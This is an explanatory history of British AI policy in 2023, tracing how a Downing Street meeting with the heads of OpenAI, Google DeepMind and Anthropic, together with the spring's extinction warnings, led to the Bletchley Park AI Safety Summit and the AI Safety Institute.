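# The 2023 Downing Street meeting with AI lab leaders and the origins of the Bletchley summit

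## What was the Bletchley summit, and where did British AI policy stand before it?

The AI Safety Summit was an international conference on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The British government held it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the country house north-west of London where codebreakers worked on the German Enigma cipher during the Second World War. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced the summit in early June, two weeks after he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. Because those three companies were building the systems that the summit would discuss, the timing raises the question of how much they influenced the decision to hold it.

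The government focused the agenda mainly on "frontier AI", its term for the most capable general-purpose models of the time. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind the chatbot ChatGPT, can write, translate, summarise and program, whereas older AI systems mostly did one job each. Very few companies could afford to train models at that level, and most of them were American.

### Who came and what they agreed

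About 150 ministers, heads of government, company executives, academics and campaigners took part, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Twenty-eight countries and the European Union sent representatives. Vice-President Kamala Harris represented the United States, and China sent a vice-minister of science and technology. The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) included the Alignment Research Center and the Center for AI Safety, which worry about AI escaping human control. It also included the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which are better known for their work on the harms of systems already in use.

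On the first day all the governments present, including China's, agreed a joint statement, which the British published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, either through misuse or because their makers failed to keep them under control. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The text does not use the words "extinction" or "existential", and it imposes no binding duties. The signatories resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies suited to their own circumstances, but they put "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the companies developing frontier AI.

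A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Elon Musk's xAI and the three labs. China was not in this group. The governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders test frontier models, before and after release, for risks to national security, public safety and society. Each government would be responsible for the models developed in its own country, which left the United States with most of them. Britain was to get access through a separate promise by companies at the summit to let a new British body test their models before release.

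That body was the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak launched the same day. In a closing speech quoted in City AM's *No more marking own homework on AI says Sunak*, he said that until then only the companies had tested the safety of new models. No law required the companies to keep their promises under the new arrangement. According to LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models before* release, Sunak conceded at his press conference that "binding requirements" would probably have to come, but he wanted to move quickly without them.

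The governments also backed an expert report on the state of the science. Britain commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the writing group, with an advisory panel from the participating countries. Bengio is a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The report later became the International AI Safety Report. South Korea and France agreed to host the next summits, and the meetings have continued since.

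Some delegates wanted much more. The Chair's Summary lists proposals that the participants put off to later meetings, without saying who made them. They included turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law, presuming a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe (at least above some level of capability), and having governments test models while the companies were still training them. Because the British wrote the summary, it is a better guide to what the participants discussed than to how much support each idea had.

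### The three labs in May 2023

OpenAI, based in San Francisco, began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory and later added a commercial arm, with Microsoft as its main backer. Sam Altman was its chief executive. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within two months the chatbot had more than 100 million monthly users, according to the *AI foundation models report* by CSIRO, Australia's science agency. GPT-4, a much stronger model, followed in March 2023.

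Google DeepMind was based in London but owned by a company in California. Demis Hassabis, a British neuroscientist and former games designer, founded DeepMind with two colleagues in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its own AI research team, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group. British ministers were proud of the company, and the government called Britain the birthplace of Google DeepMind when it announced the summit's venue in *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*.

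Anthropic was the youngest of the three. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, founded it in San Francisco in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI staff. They wanted to give safety higher priority. Anthropic released its first chatbot, Claude, in March 2023.

### British policy before the meeting

Britain had no general AI law, and its government did not want one. Since 2018 ministers had held that each sector's regulator was best placed to deal with AI in that sector. For example, the medicines regulator would deal with AI in medical devices, and the financial regulator with AI in lending.

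In September 2021 the UK government's *National AI Strategy* included a short passage on the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a system with abilities as broad as a person's that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The government wrote that it took this risk "seriously". It told its Office for AI to coordinate an assessment of long-term safety across departments, and promised to work with the security services and leading researchers on how to prevent catastrophic risks. These were the last two of ten listed actions. The first was a white paper on regulation, due in early 2022.

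The white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), came out on 29 March, more than a year late. In it, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, kept the existing regulators in charge and gave them five principles to apply. AI systems should be safe and secure, and people should be able to find out how they work. The systems should treat people fairly, and someone should be accountable for what they do. Anyone harmed by an AI decision should be able to challenge it and have it put right.

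The principles had no legal force. Ministers expected to require regulators to "have due regard" to them later, but only if the voluntary approach fell short. The government would not create a new AI regulator, and it would not legislate at first, because acting too early might burden business. It would regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, because a chatbot poses different risks when it summarises an article than when it gives medical advice.

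Existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers, comes up in a box about a proposed central team that would monitor risks across the economy. The team would also watch for dangers that ministers described as "high impact but low probability", giving as examples an existential threat from artificial general intelligence and biosecurity threats that involve AI. In the next paragraph, the government warns that a pro-innovation approach means tolerating some risk. To illustrate what AI could do wrong, it chose smaller harms: deepfake pornography, a biased credit check, a phishing campaign, and an AI assistant that recommends a dangerous activity it has found online.

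The box mattered because a civil service usually starts to deal with a risk by putting it on an official register. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published a response in which one researcher called the passage encouraging and offered to help. But the government did not fund work on the subject, set a deadline, or plan to raise it with other countries.

The white paper is more revealing about foundation models, the large models trained on vast amounts of data that companies then adapt to many tasks. By the autumn the government would be calling these systems frontier AI. Ministers recognised that such models would escape oversight because no single regulator was responsible for them. They suggested tracking the computing power used in training and perhaps making developers report models above a certain size. But they concluded that specific regulation would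 be "premature" and might stifle innovation, so they would only monitor the models for the time being.

### A Taskforce for building, then for testing

Ministers were much keener to have foundation models than to regulate them. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, the AI Council, the government's independent advisers on AI, sent the government a memo urging rapid action to build national capability in the technology, according to the council's *The UK foundation Models Opportunity* (2023). On 13 March 2023 the government announced a taskforce in its Integrated Review Refresh, an update of its security and foreign policy. The taskforce was to "advance UK sovereign capability in foundation models", so that Britain would not have to depend on other countries for them. The announcement cited ChatGPT and Google's rival, Bard, as evidence of what the technology could do, but did not mention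 extreme risk.

On 24 April, the UK government announced the taskforce's funding in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. Ministers modelled the unit on the taskforce that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines and had it report directly to Sunak and Donelan. They meant to spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Donelan called the safety and reliability of these systems "the greatest capability we can develop", but her stated reason was that the public and business would then trust AI enough to use it. Matt Clifford, who chaired the government's research funding agency ARIA, would advise on setting up the unit. By August he was one of Sunak's two representatives preparing the summit.

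By mid-June the order of priorities had changed. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, published on 18 June, announced Hogarth as the unit's chairman. He had invested in AI companies and written about the field for years, and he agreed to sell his personal stakes in firms building foundation models. His main job over the coming months would be safety research ahead of the summit. AI companies had by then promised the Taskforce "early or priority access" to their models.

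On 7 September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. A minister told UK Parliament that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risk at the frontier. The unit's first report, the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), argued that without a neutral tester, AI companies would be "marking their own homework". That statement of the mission mentions neither public services nor sovereign capability, which had been the focus of the April announcement. In under eight months, the unit's purpose had changed from helping Britain build and buy AI to testing AI made by others. In November the AI Safety Institute put the Taskforce "on a permanent footing", in the words of the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

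### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- December 2022: The AI Council urges the government to build national capability in foundation models.
- 13 March 2023: The government announces the Taskforce.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, and Anthropic releases Claude.
- 29 March 2023: The government publishes its white paper on AI regulation.
- 24 April 2023: The Taskforce gets its first £100 million.
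- 24 May 2023: Sunak meets Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street.
- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes its one-sentence warning about extinction.
- 7 June 2023: The government announces a global summit on AI safety for the autumn.
- 18 June 2023: Ian Hogarth becomes chair of the Taskforce.
- 24 August 2023: The government names Bletchley Park as the venue and sets the dates.
- 4 September 2023: The government publishes five objectives for the summit.
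- 7 September 2023: The Taskforce becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce.
- 25 October 2023: The government publishes a discussion paper on the risks of frontier AI.
- 26 October 2023: Sunak gives a speech on AI risk at the Royal Society in London.
- 27 October 2023: Seven leading AI companies publish their safety policies.
- 1 November 2023: The summit opens, and the governments present agree the Bletchley Declaration.
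- 2 November 2023: Governments and companies agree on testing, and Sunak launches the AI Safety Institute.

### Ten weeks

At the end of March the government thought it was too early to regulate foundation models and left existential risk to a monitoring team that did not yet exist. On 7 June the same prime minister called an international summit on AI safety. The 2021 strategy shows that officials already knew of the subject, and the April plans for the Taskforce included safety work, but by June it mattered more to ministers. The risk had taken up only part of one box in a long paper on regulation, and the prime minister would now spend months of diplomacy on it.

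The government announced the summit ten weeks after publishing the white paper. The Downing Street meeting and the extinction statement both came in the last two of those weeks. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank that works on extreme risks, responded to the public consultation on the white paper. CLTR's *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, the technology department, observed that "a lot has happened in the world of AI since March" and listed heightened concern about risks to society as a whole among the major developments.

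## Who was warning of extinction in the spring of 2023?

Campaigners, academics and an investor who knew the labs well gave many public warnings about AI in the ten weeks between the white paper and the announcement of the summit. The heads of the three labs became more involved from May onwards, but they asked for much milder measures.

### Outside the three labs

The first was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* made the news on 29 March, the day the British white paper came out. It called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably. OpenAI had written that independent review might "at some point" be important before anyone started to train future systems, and the signatories answered, "That point is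 now." In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that other AI research could go on and that companies could keep selling the systems they had already released.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on the first day, led by Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Some of them ran AI companies, including Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and would launch a competitor, xAI, in July, so he stood to gain if the leading labs slowed down. The three labs did not write the letter. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, a New York Times report on the later extinction statement, noted that the pause letter had drawn few signatures from the leading labs, whose work it would have stopped.

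Ian Hogarth signed the letter and went further two weeks later in an essay for the Financial Times, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (Hogarth, 2023). He described a dinner in London at which he asked an AI researcher how far off artificial general intelligence was. "It's possible from now onwards," the researcher replied. Hogarth used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that learns by itself and can transform the world around it. He wrote that such a machine might make the human race obsolete or destroy it, and that a handful of private companies were racing to build it without democratic oversight.

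Hogarth and a co-author had found in 2021 that fewer than 100 people across the main labs were working to prevent this through alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Alignment researchers made up about 2 per cent of DeepMind's staff and 7 per cent of OpenAI's. The share at Anthropic was 42 per cent, but Hogarth thought the company was "locked in the same race".

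He wanted governments to control access to the most advanced computing hardware before the end of 2023, because new chips would soon let companies train models with up to 100 times as much computing power. He also wanted governments to question the labs' leaders under oath about their timelines and safety failures, with independent experts cross-examining them. His most radical idea was "the Island", a highly secure facility, cut off from outside networks, that would be the only legal place to work on God-like AI. Companies could not sell such a system until they had proved it safe. He based the idea on Cern, the European physics laboratory that governments run jointly, and wanted a plan to turn the existing companies into something similar.

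Hogarth had backed more than 50 AI start-ups since 2014 and owned a small stake in Anthropic. But his plan would have ended Anthropic as a private business, so it is hard to read the essay as lobbying for his investments. In June the government put him in charge of its Taskforce.

Geoffrey Hinton had spent decades working on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI, and had shared a Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for that work. On 1 May he confirmed that he had left Google the week before, after ten years there part-time, according to CNN's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's 'dangers'*. He denied that he had left to criticise the company. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quoted him as saying that he wanted to talk about the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", which he said had "acted very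 responsibly". He asked scientists to make sure that they can control AI before they expand it any further. He had already told CBS News that human extinction caused by a misaligned AI was "not inconceivable", according to Hogarth's essay.

### The labs in Washington

On 4 May Vice-President Harris met the heads of leading AI companies at the White House, and President Biden dropped by. Roose wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all took part, but Hassabis is not on the official list of participants (White House, 2023). It names four chief executives: Altman, Amodei, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google, which owned Hassabis's lab. The list is the better evidence because the White House published it on the day of the meeting and it matches the text above it, which refers to "four American companies".

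The meeting is also weak evidence of developer advocacy. The White House account mostly covers what officials told the companies, chiefly that they must make sure their products are safe before releasing them. Officials listed risks to safety, security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values, but not extinction. The two sides discussed how open the companies should be, how to test their systems, and how to protect them from attack. The account does not include what Altman and Amodei said about any of this.

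Altman's own position is much clearer from his sworn testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May, which Hendrix (2023) published as a rush transcript in *Transcript* the same day. Altman told the senators that government intervention would be "critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful models". He suggested that the United States might require companies to get a licence and pass tests before developing or releasing any model above a certain level of capability. He also supported independent audits and wanted the government to look at "opportunities for global coordination". A week later OpenAI proposed an international agency for the most powerful systems.

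Altman was much less direct about extinction. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out an earlier statement in which Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs, and asked him for his biggest nightmare. Altman replied that he was optimistic about jobs, and advised the senators to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the industry who was testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. Altman then said he most feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which "could happen in a lot of different ways", but he did not repeat his earlier warning in either answer.

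The companies disagreed about what regulation to ask for. Christina Montgomery of IBM told the same hearing that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI and not the technology, which was close to the approach in the British white paper. The licences Altman proposed would have applied to the models themselves. Blumenthal thanked both witnesses for also meeting senators privately, so the public testimony was only part of the companies' lobbying.

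Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* described Altman's approach as "a smart maneuver", because a company that expects regulation benefits from appearing to welcome it and helping to shape it. His later conduct gives that reading some support. Fortune (2025) reported that when Altman returned to the Senate that year, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". He may have changed his mind, or adjusted to a Congress that had lost interest in licences.

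### The extinction statement

Hassabis, Amodei and Altman signed a public warning on 30 May. In the extinction statement, a single sentence of 22 words, the signatories called for reducing the risk that AI causes extinction to be "a global priority", like other threats to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not say how likely extinction is, when it might happen or how AI would cause it, and it does not call for any particular policy.

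The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, kept its *Statement on AI Risk* short on purpose. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who were worried about powerful AI but disagreed about the details, and that "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. In a short preamble, the Center explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. It wanted everyone to see how many experts shared that concern.

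The statement was short enough that people with incompatible aims could sign it. In March, Bengio had called for a halt to the training that Altman was doing. A signature therefore shows that someone thought the risk deserved a government's attention, but it is very little evidence of what they wanted the government to do.

No company seems to have drafted the statement. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had "initiated" it, while the Center for AI Safety said in its newsletter that it wrote the statement. Both accounts can be true if Krueger had the idea and the Center settled the wording. The Center listed Krueger's affiliation as Cambridge. Hendrycks had founded the Center after his doctorate at Berkeley. Time's *Dan Hendrycks* reported that he became safety adviser to xAI, an AI developer, soon after the statement, but xAI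 did not launch until July.

Roose reported that the organisers first showed the text to a few well-known scientists, including Hinton, and that it then reached several of the major labs, where some employees signed. Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, a report for Australia's ABC, wrote that the Center for AI Safety published the statement "after convincing major industry players to come out publicly". Hendrycks called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. On these accounts, campaigners recruited the executives. The Center confirmed each signature by email or through personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), to try to avoid the fake names that had embarrassed the organisers of the pause letter.

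Neither the Center nor Roose said when the three lab leaders signed. The text had been going round the labs before 30 May, so they could have signed either before or after they met Sunak on 24 May. They may have already agreed to make the warning public when they met him, or they may not yet have decided to sign. The order of publication alone cannot show whether the statement and the meeting were parts of one effort.

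More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication. They included the two most-cited computer scientists, Hinton and Bengio, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. Executives from Microsoft and Google signed, as did those from the three labs. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed, and LeCun, who led its AI research, had mocked the pause letter and called people with such worries "doomers". Most of the prominent signatories worked in North America or Britain, but the list also included professors from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a researcher from the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence, and a former president of Estonia. Some signatories worked outside computing, such as the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the philosopher Peter Singer.

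### Whose names made the news

The Center's press release had the headline "Top AI Scientists Warn", and it named Hinton and Bengio before any executive. News editors mostly put the industry first instead, and none of the six headlines cited here mentioned scientists. The New York Times, in its headline for Roose's report, credited "industry leaders", as did Engadget in *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war*. DW credited executives in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), and the ABC credited the "tech world". Fortune named one man in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023), and Popular Science attributed the statement to the largest companies in *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*.

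The articles were more balanced than their headlines, which alone would have led a reader to think that the companies had written the statement. DW named Hinton and Bengio ahead of the chief executives, and Popular Science began its list with Hinton. But Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described the signatories as "industry professionals" and named Altman and Hassabis before Hinton. Six outlets are a small sample, and none of them is British, so they are an imperfect guide to what ministers in London were reading.

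The press probably emphasized the executives because, as Roose noted, they were in "the unusual position" of arguing that a technology they were racing to build was gravely dangerous. That was more newsworthy than a professor's worry. Editors had treated the pause letter similarly in March, when Fortune led with Musk and Wozniak. With only academics behind it, the statement would probably have had less coverage, but it would still have drawn attention, because Hinton's resignation had made headlines around the world four weeks earlier with no chief executive involved.

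### Were the warnings advertising, or a distraction?

Since the pause letter, critics had made two main complaints. One was that talk of extinction advertised the companies' products by making them sound powerful. According to Hogarth's essay, the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, called the idea of dangerous God-like AI "hype" that companies used to attract attention and capital.

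Advertising does not explain the warnings from outside the labs very well. The pause letter would have stopped the leading companies' next products, Hogarth wrote that he could no longer invest in companies that contributed to the race, and Hinton gave up his job. Advertising is a better explanation for the executives' warnings, since they kept building AI. But some of them had given such warnings long before they had much to sell. Hogarth quoted Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, as calling AI the "number one risk for this century" in 2011, three years before Google bought the company. Legg may have wanted to impress investors even then. Hendrycks's account of executives who had worried in private is harder to explain as advertising, because private worries would not have promoted anything. The executives could have believed the warning and also seen that it was good for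 business.

The other complaint was that fear of extinction distracted from harms AI was already causing. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made it in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the same day as the statement. They accepted that advances in AI might have raised the chance of a rogue system wiping out humanity, but argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. In their view, if the signatories thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. If the signatories thought the danger was further off, as Lazar and colleagues believed most did, governments should first deal with the harms and inequality AI was already producing.

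They also thought the statement should have concentrated on the people who use AI, who could do great damage with its help long before it could do similar damage by itself. In their view, the people most likely to misuse a new technology to gather wealth and power are those who control it, which in this case meant the executives who had signed. The rules those executives were proposing would "further cement their power". This worry about regulatory capture applied much more to Altman's licences than to the statement, which proposed no rules. Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar also argued against concentrating on a rogue superintelligence, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, an essay for the magazine Noema. Lajoie and Sridhar were professors at Bengio's own university, so the academics were divided too.

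Hendrycks replied to the charge of distraction in the press release, where he said the industry and governments should confront the risk of extinction "as we grapple with immediate AI risks", including malicious use and misinformation. He answered the point about urgency by saying that few people had thought about pandemics before Covid-19, and that it was "not too early" to set up institutions for AI. Hogarth had argued in April that present and future harms overlap, and that an industry spending billions of dollars could afford to tackle both. He noted that Gebru herself had called trying to build artificial general intelligence "an inherently unsafe practice", a view close to that of the people she criticised.

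Two political scientists later tested whether warnings of existential risk distract people from other concerns about AI. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with over 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digital research programme in Zurich. They presented AI's risks in different ways and then measured what worried participants. Those who read dramatic warnings remained very concerned about present problems. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public discourse "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

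That is good evidence against the idea that the public can worry about only one thing at a time. It is weaker evidence about governments, because a minister who spends the summer preparing one summit has less time for other work. The critics were concerned about politicians' priorities as well as the public's.

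## What was said in Downing Street on 24 May 2023?

On 24 May 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met Sunak in the Cabinet Room at 10 Downing Street. The extinction statement was published on 30 May, and the government announced the summit on 7 June. The fullest accounts of the meeting are a joint statement issued the same day, a 2025 magazine report and Sunak's own recollection from 2026. They agree that the men discussed the dangers of AI, but not on who raised the subject or what resulted.

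### Three accounts

The UK government published the joint statement as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). It refers to the three men only by their companies, but a Reuters report carried in the Inquirer, *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023), names them. Chloe Smith, the technology secretary, joined them. She was standing in for Michelle Donelan, who was on maternity leave, according to City A.M.'s *Sunak to meet Google boss for AI threat talks*.

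According to the statement, Sunak defended the March white paper as an "agile response", accepted that regulation would have to keep pace with the technology, and described Britain as "well placed to lead the international discussion" about guardrails. He and the chief executives then discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". They also discussed what precautions the labs might take voluntarily and how countries could work together on safety and regulation.

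The chief executives promised to help the government respond to the speed of innovation and to work closely with the Taskforce. The promise about the Taskforce directly follows a passage on better public services, though the next sentence adds that the Taskforce will also develop approaches to AI safety. The statement does not mention a summit, a declaration or access to models. But it was a joint statement by the prime minister and the heads of the labs, and it used the phrase "existential threats". Two months earlier, the government's white paper had discussed existential risk only in one box.

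The second account is Billy Perrigo's report on the AI Safety Institute, *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (TIME, 2025). According to Perrigo, Sunak and his officials sat along one side of the cabinet table, facing the three men and some of their advisers. After a polite discussion of what AI could do for the British economy, Sunak surprised his guests by saying he wanted to talk about the risks. He asked why they had signed a worrying declaration that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He also invited them to a summit Britain was planning for November, and got each of them to agree to let the government test new models before release.

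Perrigo attributed the question about the declaration to "two people with knowledge of the meeting". He gave no source for the invitation or the agreement on access, although the same people may have been his source for both.

Sunak gave a different account in *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of the podcast Tools and Weapons, in an interview with Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft. The episode came out on 1 June 2026, but the two men recorded it around the start of President Trump's trip to China in May. Sunak said the three had come to Downing Street to leave him with "two strong messages". One was that the technology was improving so quickly that it had surprised even them. The other was that it brought new risks, which he would have to deal with while in office and should start thinking about.

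Sunak said he reflected on this overnight and told his team the next day, "We need to do something about this." World leaders already had the G7 and the G20, but he wanted a separate forum for AI. Companies would have to attend too, because they were developing this technology, whereas governments had developed nuclear weapons. He did not mention a declaration or any promise of access to models that day.

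### How good are the witnesses?

The joint statement is the only one of the three that dates from the day itself, and both sides put their names to it, so it is good evidence for what it includes. Its omissions are much weaker evidence that a topic was not discussed, because a government would not usually reveal plans for a summit before speaking to its allies. The statement may also list topics in a different order from the conversation.

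TIME's sources were speaking up to 20 months after the meeting, and although they had knowledge of it, they may not have attended. Their account flatters Sunak, who confronts three powerful executives and wins a concession from each. It would also suit anyone who had helped to set up the AI Safety Institute, the subject of TIME's report. It is hard to say how much to discount their account without knowing who they were.

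Sunak was in the room and spoke under his own name, but he was speaking three years later, after becoming an adviser to both Anthropic and Microsoft. *Rishi Sunak On AI* (Elliott, 2026), an interview in the magazine The House, also mentions these jobs. In the podcast, he told Microsoft's president that the head of Anthropic had come forward to warn him. That account reflects well on Anthropic, but it also gives the companies some credit that Sunak could have claimed himself, since in TIME's version he was the one who insisted on discussing the risks.

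One detail of Sunak's account looks wrong. He said "from memory" that the only other time the three had done something like this together was at a congressional hearing, but Altman testified to the Senate on 16 May without the other two. Sunak may have been thinking of the White House meeting on 4 May, although Hassabis is not on the official list for it. He may still have remembered his own meeting correctly, but this apparent mistake is a reason not to rely on the details of his account.

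### What had Sunak already heard?

Sunak's story depends partly on the warning being new to him. British ministers publish logs of their meetings with outside organisations, and these show that he had already met two of the three labs that year. The UK Government's *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, January to March 2023* (2023) lists a meeting with OpenAI in February, and its *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, April to June 2023* (2023) lists one with DeepMind in April. The logs of the technology department, DSIT (2023), and of the Cabinet Office (2023) include several meetings between other ministers and people who were worried about AI.

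| Date in 2023 | Minister | Guest | Purpose in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February | Sunak | OpenAI | Uses of AI in public services; demonstration of a model |
| 24 April | Sunak | DeepMind | Opportunities and risks of frontier AI; Britain's role in developing it |
| 26 April | Donelan | DeepMind | AI |
| 27 April | Donelan | Anthropic | AI |
| 10 May | Smith; Jonathan Berry, a junior technology minister | Geoffrey Hinton | AI |
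| 18 May | Alex Burghart, a Cabinet Office minister | Geoffrey Hinton | AI risks |
| 24 May | Sunak | The three labs | Risks and opportunities of frontier AI |
| 26 May | Sunak | Alphabet and Google | The white paper and guardrails; Google's investments in Britain |
| 14 June | Smith | Dario Amodei | AI |

The April meeting took place on the day the government announced the Taskforce's first £100 million, a month before the meeting Sunak remembered as the turning point. Risk was already on the agenda. In *The silent coup*, a New Statesman investigation, Dunn (2026) reported that Hassabis briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, but did not date the briefing. It could have been the April meeting, the one on 24 May, or a conversation that is not in the logs, which list the company but not the people it sent.

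Dunn also wrote that Altman met Sunak in early 2023 and played him a convincing deepfake of "his own voice". This was probably the February meeting, since the log includes a demonstration. Officials recorded the meeting's purpose as public services, but the deepfake would also have shown Sunak something about the risks of fraud and disinformation.

Sunak had been discussing the risks of AI with at least one of the three companies for a month, so the meeting on 24 May cannot have been his introduction to the subject. He may still have found the warning that day more striking than anything he had heard before, because three competitors gave it together.

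### Who raised the risks?

TIME's account that Sunak surprised his guests is hard to accept as it stands. Altman had suggested licences for powerful models at a Senate hearing eight days earlier, and DeepMind had discussed the risks with Sunak in April. The purpose of the 24 May meeting in the log is "the risks and opportunities from frontier AI development", with the risks first, so the visitors should have expected the risks to come up.

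The wording of the log is not conclusive, because officials may have written or edited the entry afterwards, when risk had become the main focus. The government published the log in October, shortly before the summit, and the joint statement does not use the term "frontier AI", which became the government's usual phrase later that year.

Dunn's investigation suggests that Downing Street may have asked for the warning. Henry de Zoete had worked on the campaign to leave the European Union and then in Silicon Valley with Altman. When he arrived in Downing Street, he told Simon Case, the head of the civil service, that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned officials at the White House that they did not fully understand what their models were doing or what risk the models might pose. De Zoete then arranged for the British government to have the same briefing.

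Dunn did not identify this briefing as the meeting on 24 May. He put de Zoete's arrival in 2022, whereas the publicly recorded White House meeting took place in May 2023. He may have meant an earlier, private visit. But he also placed Hinton's warning to Burghart "shortly after" ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and if that was the meeting in the Cabinet Office log, it took place more than five months after the release. Dunn's dates are loose enough that the briefing de Zoete arranged could well have been the one on 24 May.

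If so, the two main versions are easier to reconcile. The chief executives came with a warning, as Sunak remembered, but they came because one of his advisers had asked for it. Sunak could still have been the first to mention risk, after some pleasantries about the economy, and his guests could have been surprised by how directly he put it. This account is a guess. Who initiated the meeting matters for judging developer advocacy, because executives who answer a government's request for a briefing are doing less lobbying than executives who ask for a meeting to raise the alarm.

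The joint statement supports the substance of what Sunak remembered. It mentions both the "speed of innovations" and existential threats, which match the two messages he described. But it describes "the PM and CEOs" discussing the risks together, so it does not show who spoke first.

### Was a summit already planned?

The two versions contradict each other most directly on the summit. According to TIME, Sunak invited the three men to it on 24 May, but Sunak says he had the idea that night and told his team the next day.

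Sunak is unlikely to have invited anyone to a November summit. When the government announced the event on 7 June, it gave only the season, and it did not set the dates until late August. Perrigo knew when the summit took place and may have added the month himself. Sunak may still have mentioned a gathering of some kind without giving a date.

Press coverage at the end of that week suggests that the plan was not yet settled. In *Sunak and Google plot way to keep an eye on AI*, a Daily Mail report of 27 May, Churchill wrote that Sunak was "under pressure from his own MPs" to host an annual international summit on AI. Churchill probably would not have written this if Sunak was known to have already decided to hold one. Churchill also reported that Sunak now thought the white paper was out of date, only days after the joint statement had defended it.

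The article was prompted by Sunak's meeting on 26 May with Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, at a government office in Darlington, in north-east England. City A.M. reported that Downing Street had refused to confirm the meeting in advance. If Sunak's memory is right, he had told his team the day before to bring world leaders and companies together, and Pichai was an obvious person to consult.

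The UK Government's official account, *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023), is only a few sentences long. They discussed Google's role in British technology, how to combine the right guardrails with innovation, and "possible opportunities for industry and international collaboration" on safe AI, and agreed to stay in touch. The account doesn't mention a summit or existential risk. Churchill wrote that the two men were to discuss an international agency to police AI, which was closer to what OpenAI had proposed earlier that week than to a conference.

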